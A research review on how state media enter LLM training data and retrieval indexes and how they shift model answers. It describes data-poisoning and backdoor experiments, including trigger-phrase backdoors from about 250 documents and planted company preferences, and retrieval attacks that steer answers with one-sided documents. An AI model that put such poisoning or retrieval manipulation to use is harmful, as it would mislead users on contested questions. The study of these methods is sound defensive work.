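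The total counts an article again each time it appears in a new crawl. Counting each web address only once leaves 58 million articles. Nearly all the repetition is in English, where the number falls from 79 million to 21 million, so the average English article appears almost four times. A model is more likely to memorise text that appears often in its training data.

State media fell from 0.36 percent of all pages in the English web corpus in 2013 to 0.19 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the share of those state media pages that came from state-controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 percent. Multiplying these percentages by the number of pages in the first and last crawls gives roughly 300,000 state-controlled pages in the first and 350,000 in the last. Pages from independent state media, such as public broadcasters, fell from roughly 470,000 to about 20,000. The state-controlled share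 therefore rose between the two crawls mainly because there were far fewer independent pages.

In late 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled from one crawl to the next, while the number from independent outlets held steady. This raised the controlled share of state media from under 40 percent to about 60 percent, where it stayed for several years. Li and colleagues do not identify the cause. The outlets may have published more, or Common Crawl may have started visiting more of their pages.

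The later shift happened because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues date the shift to late 2024 and, based on this pattern, attribute it to publishers blocking crawlers. But it seems to have started earlier. In their counts for each crawl, the controlled share was already about 70 percent in autumn 2023 and stayed around 80 percent through most of 2024, before climbing to 93 percent in the first half of 2025.

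This timing mostly supports their explanation, because the first of those jumps came as the share of reputable news sites blocking Common Crawl rose from 4.8 to 32.8 percent. The final increase fits less well, since blocking among reputable sites hardly grew between January and May 2025. A few large broadcasters could account for it. Australian, British and Canadian outlets, all of them independent, together supplied 18 million of the English pages, so a decision by one or two organisations could have had a large effect. Changes in which pages Common Crawl visited could also have contributed.

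Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year, so the rise in the controlled share does not come from outlets changing category. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises, from 33 to 82 percent. But about 9 million of the controlled English pages come from the US Agency for Global Media, which counts as controlled only under the 2025 labels. Russia supplied 8.3 million and China 2.4 million. The 93 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of Russian and Chinese influence.

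In smaller languages, state media can be a large part of everything a model reads. Li and colleagues' counts for some of the 114 languages show how widely the share varies:

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Controlled outlets' share of those pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
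| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur figure is only about 30,000 pages. With so little other text in the language, one or two outlets can supply much of what a model learns about politics in Uyghur. But the figure does not show which government benefits. The remaining 41.5 percent of the state media pages come from unlabeled outlets, and the controlled category now includes Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster that has long published in Uyghur and been highly critical of Beijing. A high share is not a sign of control either, since the Norwegian pages all come from independent outlets.

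All these percentages are shares of the whole web, including shopping sites and recipes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the share of news pages would be more informative, but they did not calculate it. A model's answer to a question about a border dispute draws on a small part of its training data, and state media probably make up far more than 0.19 percent of that part.

### State text on other websites

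Counting web addresses also misses state text that appears elsewhere, such as a scripted article in a commercial newspaper. Waight and colleagues instead searched for the wording, comparing the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million documents, with their reference set of scripted articles and articles from the Xuexi Qiangguo app.

The comparison breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and scores how many of them two documents share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical sets. The researchers counted any score of 0.2 or more as a match, rather than requiring exact copies, because web pages also contain advertisements and other clutter. Human readers who checked matched pairs generally suspected that one document had copied from the other or that both had a common source.

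More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese corpus. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3.3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. State wording is therefore concentrated in the documents from which a model learns about Chinese politics.

Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest were on other sites, which suggests that most of the state's wording reaches the corpus through people and organisations that repeat it. This helps explain why Li and colleagues, who counted only the outlets' own domains, found that state media supplied just 0.2 percent of Chinese pages. Blocking a list of state outlets would leave most of the copied text in place.

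Waight and colleagues note that the matched documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. The ratio is high partly because this corpus contains little of Wikipedia, which developers often add separately. A fairer comparison, which searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, still found 12 times as many matches for the state text.

The 1.64 percent is probably too low as a measure of the state's reach, because the reference set includes only two of the many ways the Chinese government shapes the news. It could also be too high, because a match shows shared wording, not agreement. An article that quoted a script at length to criticise it would count, as would a page that reprinted the same official speech as the script. The researchers also did not check the matched text for accuracy.

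### What models have memorised

Finding state text in an open corpus does not prove that a particular company trained on it, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised such text. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of the state text and a similar number typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one would take fewer than four single-character edits for every ten characters.

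Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases. They did at least as well on these as on phrases from ordinary web pages. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the others, so the models had very probably been trained on this wording. The test cannot identify the source, which could be the *People's Daily*, a school's website or a foreign newspaper.

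The team has since repeated the test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion site, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Solomon Messing, a team member, writes in *state media llm* that the increase is substantial.

Some of that increase may come from changes in the test. The researchers let the newer models write up to four times as much and told them to continue the text without comment. They also counted a match anywhere in the answer rather than only at its start. They applied this matching rule to the older models too, but longer answers have more chances to match. The comparison within each model is more reliable, and it still supports the original finding that models complete state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

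DFRLab tested whether the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no post-training, could reproduce whole articles. When given the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from RT, the model produced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The result shows that state text can reach a model, but the article is not an example of accurate but slanted content because it promoted the false story that there were American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

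The same method failed with Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages during 2023, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. DFRLab takes this as a sign that a page can be in the archive but not in a model's training data, and Meta does filter the text before using it. But models memorise only a small part of their training data, so Llama may have trained on those pages without being able to reproduce them. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a text was left out, even though a successful one is good evidence that a model was trained on it.

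This uncertainty affects the audit's most widely quoted figure. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that this will "almost certainly" skew future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. But a single monthly crawl contains around 2 billion pages, and DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from the Pravda pages. Most of them appeared after December 2023, when Llama's training data ends. The pages may still influence answers on subjects that few other sites cover, but their presence in the archive does not show that any developer kept them for training.

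DFRLab's best example of accurate state content is the press release for *The Legacy of War*, CGTN's documentary about the Iraq War. Llama reproduced it almost word for word. DFRLab links the release to the Glassbridge sites, whose press releases are in a form Common Crawl can save. But the copy DFRLab shows comes from PR Newswire, which distributes announcements for paying clients. Llama could have learned the text there or from any other site that reprinted it.

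## What training on state content does to a model

The surest way to measure how state news affects a language model would be to train two copies of a leading model, one with the news and one without it, and compare their answers. Training even one such model costs too much for academic researchers, and no large developer seems to have published such a comparison. Researchers instead take small open models, train them on text they choose, and measure how the answers change.

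### Further training on Chinese state news

Waight and colleagues ran the most direct test, using Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Meta had trained it on very little Chinese text, so its training data probably contained almost no Chinese state media.

The researchers made three copies of the model and continued pretraining each on a different collection of Chinese text. The first collection was newspaper articles that the central government had scripted. The second was unscripted articles from the same state-controlled newspapers. The third was a sample of ordinary web pages, excluding any that shared much wording with state text.

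The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens (word fragments) and saved a version after every 6,400 examples. They then gave every saved version, and the original model, the same short post-training on about 6,700 instructions with answers, mostly in English, so that each could answer questions.

The test consisted of 144 questions in Chinese about China, its institutions and its leaders. For each question, GPT-4o compared the retrained model's answer with the original model's and picked the one that reflected more positively on China. If the extra training had changed nothing, it would have picked each model about half the time. After 6,400 scripted examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, it picked the retrained model almost 80 percent of the time. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. GPT-4o may be biased, but it judged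 all three copies, so its bias can't easily explain the differences between them.

A win rate measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a slight change in tone across most answers could produce a rate of 80 percent. Waight and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and the scripted articles again produced the most positive answers about China.

Some answers changed a lot. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model said it was, with power concentrated in the central government. The copy trained on web pages also said it was. The copy trained on unscripted news said it was not and described the political system as a hybrid. The copy trained on scripts also said it was not, and called China a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

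The answers about whether China's local elections are fair show a less clear pattern. The original model already called them fair to a certain extent. The copy trained on web pages called them fair and described the electoral system as multi-party, which is misleading at best. The copy trained on unscripted news gave the most critical answer of the four, mentioning that candidates need government approval. The copy trained on scripts praised the government for punishing misconduct. A single answer from a small model is therefore weak evidence, and the average over all 144 questions is more reliable.

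The effect was mostly limited to answers about China, and answers about five other countries changed much less. It was strongest when the researchers asked in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. It carried over most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also became somewhat more favourable. This pattern gave the researchers a reason to look for differences between languages in commercial chatbots.

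The main result held when Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model. To save computing time, they had originally trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Training an even smaller set gave much the same result.

Even so, the experiment probably exaggerates what happens in a commercial model. The state articles came at the end of pretraining, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. A developer's corpus scatters state news among everything else. Waight and colleagues therefore present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely the experiment matches commercial training.

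### Separating slant from subject matter

Training on any Chinese newspaper might make a model speak well of Beijing, whoever wrote the articles. To help test this, the researchers used software to sort the articles by topic, then matched each scripted article with an unscripted one on the same broad topic, from the same year and of similar length. This gave 41,517 articles in each collection, all from the same 46 newspapers.

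The two collections therefore share a language, genre and period, and cover roughly the same mix of subjects. The main known difference is that the central government wrote one of them, so the gap between their effects is the closest available measure of how framing affects a model when the topic stays the same.

However, the articles were matched only by broad topics such as "business and finance" or "local politics", so a script about a governor's campaign against poverty could be paired with a report on a new bus route. The scripted articles may still have covered subjects that make the government look good more often, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that selection from the effect of wording.

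Repetition may also explain part of the gap. Scripts use standard political phrases, and Waight and colleagues suggest that consistent phrasing makes material easier for a model to learn. They removed duplicate articles before matching, but the same phrases can recur in different scripts. A government that repeated neutral phrases just as often might also greatly change a model's wording, though not necessarily its stance.

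The researchers do not report checking whether the articles were true, which is the most important gap for accurate but slanted content. The scripts could include accurate news, false claims and open declarations that China is a democracy. If a model trained on such declarations then calls China a democracy, it may just have learned a stated opinion. The experiment shows that government-written news shifts a model further than other controlled news does, but not that one-sided true facts alone would shift it.

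The comparison also included no independent reporting on the same events. Unscripted articles in Chinese newspapers go through censorship too, so the comparison measures only the additional effect of scripting. The full effect of state control could be larger.

### Slanted text from other sources

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) also compares texts on the same subjects. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on political text from Wikipedia and another on matching text from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a model from the AI company xAI. They then measured how often users with different politics persuaded each version to adopt their views.

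The original model and the Wikipedia version were more receptive to users on the left. The Grokipedia version was more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right. Both versions were trained the same way, so the difference between them must come from the text. But encyclopedia articles can differ in accuracy as well as slant, and a model that gives in to a user's opinion won't necessarily volunteer that opinion unprompted.

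*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), a correlational study, suggests that ordinary pretraining has a similar effect. It compares the political leaning of training data with the stances of open models, including Falcon-11B and Olmo 3 7B, on eight policy issues. The leaning of the data correlated strongly with the stances of most base models. Political leanings therefore seem to be present before developers turn a model into an assistant, although a correlation cannot show that the data caused those leanings.

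The country a training corpus comes from is a poor guide to which way a model's answers slant. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with three models that other developers built from it: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian users, and Saiga for Russian users. For each of ten disputed claims about Ukraine, they asked every model to divide 100 percent between the internationally accepted account and the Russian government's.

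In Russian, with a prompt that asked for careful analysis, Saiga gave the accepted account an average of 78 percent, MamayLM 77.5 percent, Gemma 70 percent and Lapa 50.5 percent. Lapa, a Ukrainian-oriented model, was the least resistant to Russian claims, while the Russian-oriented Saiga was the most resistant. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's training data may have included Russian-language writing that rebuts these claims, while Lapa's may have been mostly literary and everyday Ukrainian. This is a guess, because they did not examine the training data.

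Their closest example of framing concerns the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime. Lapa gave the accepted account 30 percent and Saiga gave it 95 percent, yet both answers listed mostly the same facts, such as the poor election results of far-right parties. Saiga labelled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa presented them as legitimate historical counterarguments.

Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and the scores depended heavily on the prompt. When asked in Russian, Gemma gave 35 percent to the view that Ukrainians are a distinct nation in a detailed analysis and 75 percent in a quick answer. The comparison is mainly a reason not to assume that a corpus in a country's language carries its government's views.

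### Why false claims are a different test

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026; first released in October 2025) tested the effect of false claims by further pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The new text consisted entirely of short passages about 52 simple facts, written in styles such as news reports and forum posts. Some passages gave the correct answer and others a plausible wrong one. In the false version of one fact, ice hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

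When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models gave the planted answer to 5 to 9 percent of questions. The rate rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the passages were false, and exceeded 55 percent when at least 90 percent were. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the range from 50 to 100 percent, which does not match these results.

The models mostly moved from the right answer to the wrong one without becoming less sure. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent throughout. The changes tended to come suddenly after long periods of stability, so a developer who tested a model early in training could miss them. Familiar, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which suggests that being well known does little to protect a fact from this kind of training.

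These percentages do not translate directly to the web, because a real corpus covers millions of subjects and this one covered only 52 facts. The closest equivalent would be the share of false passages among all pages about a particular fact. A government could account for 50 percent of the pages on an obscure dispute much more easily than 50 percent of the web.

The results may also not apply to slanted content, which can change what a model mentions without changing its answers to factual questions. In the invented dispute over Corrin, a false article might say that the islanders never voted in 1998. It would contradict any accurate reports of the referendum in the training data, and asking the model whether the islanders voted would show which version it had learned. The hundred accurate articles from Arden's news agency don't mention the vote. A model trained on them could still answer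 correctly that the islanders voted in 1998, yet leave the vote out when a user asks who has the better claim to the island.

That difference could make slant easier to train into a model than falsehood, since slant doesn't contradict what the model has already learned. It could also make slant easier to correct, because the model may still have the missing facts and a follow-up question could bring them out. Churina and colleagues tested a choice between a right and a wrong answer, so their results don't show which is more likely.

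### What 250 documents can do

The best-known result on poisoning involves much less text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents to the training data that began with ordinary text, continued with a particular trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the trigger. Here, that behaviour was writing gibberish after the phrase.

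The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

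The experiment by Souly and colleagues does not show that 250 slanted articles could change a model's politics. The trigger phrase appeared only in the poisoned documents, so nothing else in the training data taught the model a different way to continue it. Crimea appears in a vast number of web pages, and 250 slanted articles would be a small share of the training data about it. The experiment also required the model to behave normally without the trigger, so a change in its general political answers would have counted against the attack.

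Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues say more complex behaviours may need more data, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, but this backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued pretraining on clean text.

Graf and colleagues test the inference better, because the preferences they planted needed no trigger. They trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text mixed with short passages favouring one company over a rival. One passage said that pilots prefer Boeing planes to Airbus. The passages made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the training tokens.

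The researchers took sentences that the models had not trained on, swapped the two companies' names, and checked which version each model assigned a higher probability. A neutral model would favour the company promoted in the planted passages about half the time. Models trained without those passages did so 52 to 55 percent of the time, and training on the passages raised this share by as much as 20.7 percentage points.

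Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a rough calculation gives the amount of planted text:

planted tokens = parameters × 40 × planted share

For the 1.3-billion-parameter model at the lowest share, this is 1.3 billion × 40 × 0.00001, or 520,000 tokens. Those 520,000 tokens raised the preference by 11.2 points before post-training. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained a similar number, 420,000 tokens.

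The amount of planted text also seems to matter more here than its share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01 percent and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 percent both trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 planted tokens, and their preferences rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. This supports the part of the common inference that a small, roughly fixed amount of text can shift a preference without a trigger, at least before post-training.

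But 250 news articles are much weaker material than these passages. Every passage stated outright that one company was better, while a slanted news report may never state its conclusion, and much of its text is neutral detail. Graf and colleagues also repeated each passage around 200 times to reach 520,000 tokens, because they used only 40 passages for each pair of companies. Comparisons of two aircraft makers are probably also rarer on the web than arguments about a well-known war, so the planted text had less existing material to outweigh.

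The inference is most plausible for subjects that hardly anyone writes about, such as a minor official or a small disputed island. For these, 250 articles could be most of what a model learns about the subject, which is closer to the case of the unique trigger phrase. Even then, none of these experiments shows how many accurate articles it would take to shift a model's answers.

### How much survives post-training

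Planted preferences matter to users only if they survive post-training. Graf and colleagues post-trained their models on clean example conversations. With planted text at 0.1 percent of pretraining tokens, the preferences changed as follows, in percentage points relative to clean models of the same size:

| Parameters | Before post-training | After post-training | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
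| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

At 0.001 percent, the largest model's shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. The researchers tested only 20 pairs of sentences for each pair of companies, so differences of two or three points could easily be noise.

In these runs the planted passages looked like chat transcripts. Graf and colleagues also tried passages without speaker labels, which look more like ordinary web text. Before post-training, the unlabeled passages worked about as well, raising the largest model's preference by 18.2 points. After post-training, the effect had disappeared in the two largest models, with shifts of 0.1 and −0.3 points. This is encouraging, because news articles don't have speaker labels either.

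In Waight and colleagues' experiment, however, a clear slant remained after post-training. Their models had trained on state news just before post-training, which was short. The slant also appeared in tens of thousands of articles on many subjects, rather than in a single comparison between companies. Any of these differences could explain why more of the slant survived, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

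The language of post-training also mattered. When Waight and colleagues translated their English instructions into Chinese and repeated the experiment, the scripted articles had a smaller effect on answers in Chinese. The instructions had the same content, so post-training seems to weaken slant more when it is in the same language as the answers. If so, a developer that post-trains mostly in English could reduce slant in English answers and leave more of it in other languages. Neither team tested this in a commercial model.

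Research on backdoors gives mixed evidence about whether later training removes them. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in a model by poisoning 2 percent of the example conversations it was trained on. The backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time when the trigger was present. It stopped working after they trained the model on clean pairs of better and worse answers, a common later step called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

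Souly and colleagues describe the earlier findings as inconclusive. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that a gibberish backdoor from pretraining survived both training on example conversations and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who did not plant their backdoors during pretraining but found that they were more likely to survive in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for preferences.

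A backdoor may survive because ordinary training conversations never contain its trigger, so nothing trains the model to stop responding to it. Slant has no trigger and can appear in any answer about its subject. Post-training that rewards balanced political answers should therefore affect slant more directly than it affects a backdoor, if the people or models judging the answers can detect what is missing. Judges with no information about Corrin's referendum would have no reason to mark down an answer that omits it.

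A model that gives a balanced answer to a direct question may still be slanted in other tasks. Post-training might teach a model to present both sides when a user asks who owns Corrin, but the model might still omit the referendum from a school essay on the island's history. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities their models assigned to different sentences, so their results do not show how planted preferences would affect longer writing. To find out whether post-training removes slant or only hides it, researchers would need to test the same model on several kinds of task, before and after post-training.

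No published experiment seems to have trained a model of any size on text verified as true but selected to favour one side. No published test seems to have followed such slant through the full post-training of a leading commercial model, either. The largest model in the training experiments described here has 13 billion parameters. Li and colleagues assembled nearly equal collections of Russian and Ukrainian state news, which would be a good starting point. Researchers could check the articles for accuracy, match them by event and train one copy of a model on each side's version.

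## What retrieving one-sided documents does to an answer

Slant that a model learns in pretraining can fade during post-training. Retrieved slant does not go through post-training, because the system gives the model the documents when a user asks a question. Retrieval also takes far fewer resources to study than training, because researchers can add documents to a collection, ask the same questions again and compare the answers. They have used this method to test accurate but one-sided text directly.

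### From a skewed index to a skewed answer

A retrieval system searches an index, which is a stored collection of documents. In one common design, software converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and converts the user's question in the same way. It then scores how closely each document matches the question:

similarity(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ × ‖E(d)‖)

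E(q) and E(d) are the embeddings of the question and the document, and a score of 1 is the closest possible match. The system sorts the documents by score, keeps the top few (often five) and passes them to the model with the question. Web search engines also use keywords, links and a site's reputation, but the model still receives a short list.

The retrieval score measures how relevant a document is to the question, but not which side it takes. Suppose a user asks who owns Corrin, an invented island that Arden and Belmar both claim. The index holds a hundred articles from Arden's news agency and ten from the local newspaper. The agency's articles discuss little except ownership, so they might score about 0.82. The newspaper's articles also describe the referendum and the blockade, so they might score about 0.79. The system gives the model only the five highest-scoring articles, which in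 this case all come from the agency. The newspaper's articles therefore have no effect on the answer, although they are almost as relevant and much more informative.

The model now has five accurate documents, and a faithful summary of them will leave out the referendum. Developers often test answers for faithfulness, meaning whether the documents support each claim. Yang and colleagues point out that a one-sided answer can do well on this test. If the model included the referendum from its pretraining data, the answer would be fairer, but its faithfulness score would fall because none of the five documents supports that claim.

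Checking the documents for errors does not help either. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, ran an automated fact-checker on accurate but one-sided passages and on ordinary ones. It confirmed a larger share of the checkable sentences in the one-sided passages than in the ordinary ones. They also found that the slant of the retrieved passages carried over into the answers even when they told the model to think critically.

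Repetition can add to the effect. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested how models combine conflicting evidence, using 1,635 controversial questions and 15,058 documents. Paraphrases of one argument could persuade a model more than independent arguments. This matters for state news because a script that dozens of newspapers reprint with light changes gives a retrieval system many versions of the same argument. Documents at the start of the list also had more influence than those at the end, and larger models were less likely to change their answers.

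Two earlier projects showed that an attacker can exploit retrieval without planting a false answer. One attack in BadRAG (2024) steers the tone of an answer by presenting selected facts. Topic-FlipRAG (2025) shifted the opinions expressed in a system's answers to many related questions by altering the documents the system retrieved. Wu and Saxena report that these manipulated answers significantly affected readers' opinions.

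### Adding accurate documents on one side

The experiment by Yang and colleagues is the closest test of accurate but slanted content. They used 210 questions on 42 contested topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription and whether electronic machines are the best way to vote. Their index held more than 50,000 documents on many subjects, including arguments on both sides of each topic from ProCon, a website that collects such arguments.

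They then added short texts, typically about 66 words long, that a language model had written from ProCon's arguments. Half of the 588 texts argued for one side and half for the other, and the researchers tested each side separately. Two people checked 252 of the texts and, after reviewing the doubtful cases, judged that every one was clearly one-sided and that the source passages supported every checkable claim. This check would not have caught a mistake in ProCon's own material, but it is stricter than any in the training experiments on state news.

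The researchers measured the attack by the share of a topic's ProCon documents that they had added:

r = n / (N + n)

If a topic originally had N documents and n are added, the added share is r = n / (N + n). For example, adding 7 documents to a topic with 30 gives r = 7 / (30 + 7), or 18.9 percent. The real topics had different numbers of documents, but the average share was also 18.9 percent when the researchers added seven to each of the 42 topics. The added texts still made up less than 1 percent of the whole index.

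For each question, the system retrieved five documents and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an answer of three to five sentences. Another model, GPT-5 mini, then labelled the answer as for or against the proposal in the question, or neutral. When the researchers compared 50 of its labels with labels that one of them had reviewed, 45 agreed. The stance score is the average of these labels:

s = (answers for − answers against) / all valid answers

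The researchers left out refusals and blocked answers. If they had counted these as neutral, a system that refused more often would have looked more balanced.

| Documents added per topic | Average share | Score after adding documents for | Score after adding documents against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.043 | +0.043 |
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
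| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The scores moved further in the intended direction with each increase in the number of added documents. With seven supporting documents per topic, the model gave 78 more answers in favour than against, compared with 9 more with no added documents. With seven opposing documents, it gave 68 more answers against than in favour.

The effect of the smallest attack, which used two supporting documents, is less certain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from +0.014 to +0.215, which includes the clean index's score of +0.043. The clean answers also came from an earlier run, and the researchers had no record of its exact model version, so small differences from the clean score may not come from the documents.

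Ranking gave the added documents more places than their share would suggest. At a share of 18.9 percent, supporting texts filled an average of 1.74 of the five places, or 35 percent, and opposing texts filled 1.42. Yang and colleagues do not explain why the texts were overrepresented, but one likely reason is that each text argued almost solely about the topic, so it closely matched the questions. Wu and Saxena cite evidence that embedding-based retrieval also tends to favour text written by language models, which could have helped the added texts but might not help a human-written news report.

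Four other models gave similar results at the highest share, though the size of the effect depended on the model as well as the documents. Supporting documents produced scores from +0.318 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to +0.495 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 in between. Opposing documents produced scores between −0.314 and −0.424 for three models, but only −0.095 for Gemma.

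All the models probably depended on the documents more than a public chatbot would, because the instructions required them to use only the retrieved text and barred them from refusing or saying that the evidence was insufficient. A chatbot with web search can look for more sources or add information from its training. The experiment also covered only one retrieval system and English-language policy arguments, which state their conclusions more openly than a news report that leaves out a referendum.

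Two papers found a similar effect with articles about COVID-19 treatments. *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026) found that answers aligned with the ideological discourse of the retrieved articles, and did so more strongly when the instructions described that discourse. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) identified three such discourses in 1,117 articles and found that they carried over into answers. The strength of the effect depended partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

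### What the model adds itself

A model does not always stick to its documents, and what it adds may be slanted too. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tested four small or older models, including GPT-4o mini, on 21,727 American news articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. The models had to answer one question about each article using only its text. Software then looked for sentences that the article did not support.

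Between 7.8 and 21.3 percent of sentences had no support, depending on the model. A second program classified 67.5 percent of these unsupported sentences as left-leaning, and 63.2 percent even when the article came from a right-leaning outlet. Some of this lean may come from the labelling, because the program was far from perfect and had to label every sentence left or right, including neutral ones.

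Such additions are unlikely to cancel the slant of state sources. The article supported at least 78 percent of the sentences in Wang and colleagues' test, and a one-sided article can support every sentence of a one-sided answer.

### Retrieving state media on disputed territories

Li and colleagues tested retrieval with real state media instead of texts written for an experiment. They used BorderLines, a set of 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question asks which claimant country a territory belongs to, and the set repeats it in the claimants' languages. A question about Crimea, for example, appears in Russian, Ukrainian and English.

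The retrieved articles varied in two ways. They came either from a country's English-language state media, which mostly address foreign readers, or from its state media in other languages, which mostly address its own citizens. They also came either from only the country whose language the question was in, or from the pooled state media of all the claimants. Testing these four combinations with four models gave 16 settings.

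Li and colleagues compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered agreement in 8 of the 16 settings, made little difference in 6 and raised it in 2. When the system retrieved Wikipedia articles instead, agreement rose in 7 of 8 settings. They describe the drop as a loss of factuality, but that is too strong for disputes over sovereignty. Wikipedia is a useful common reference, but an answer that departs from it may reflect a different view of who owns the land.

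To see how far answers depended on the language of the question, the researchers calculated a relative gap:

gap = (C − O) / O

C is the rate of agreement with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory, and O is the average rate in the other claimants' languages. If C were 80 percent and O were 40 percent, the gap would be 100 percent.

The largest gaps appeared when the system retrieved English-language articles from a single country. An example would be answering a Russian question from Russia's English-language outlets. The gaps exceeded 100 percent for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R 35B. Li and colleagues suggest that articles for foreign readers may be more one-sided and that models may adopt a slant more readily from English text. They did not test which explanation matters more.

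The researchers chose single-country retrieval to imitate a language in which one state's media supply most of the available sources, as may be the case for some of the smaller languages in the web corpora. The setting is still extreme, since an ordinary search would usually find other publishers too.

The other two models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four are now old, and the researchers left tests of newer models to later work. They also did not check the retrieved articles for accuracy, so the result covers accurate and inaccurate state media together. The models had to name one country, so the test measured whose claim they accepted but not how they would have described the dispute in a longer answer.

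### Ordinary news and the war in Ukraine

News can skew an answer in the same way even when no government planned it. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 111 markets about Ukraine on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. A contract pays out if the event happens, so traders read its price as a probability. Sixty-five of the markets concerned territory, such as whether one side would control a certain town by a certain date, and the other 46 concerned diplomacy.

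The researchers asked models to predict each market's price up to seven days ahead. In the simplest condition, a model received a description of the market and its current price. In the fullest English-language condition, it also received news articles, a chart of past prices, a war map and traders' comments. The articles came mainly from Western media, with 2.8 percent from Russian sources, and the study did not involve an influence operation.

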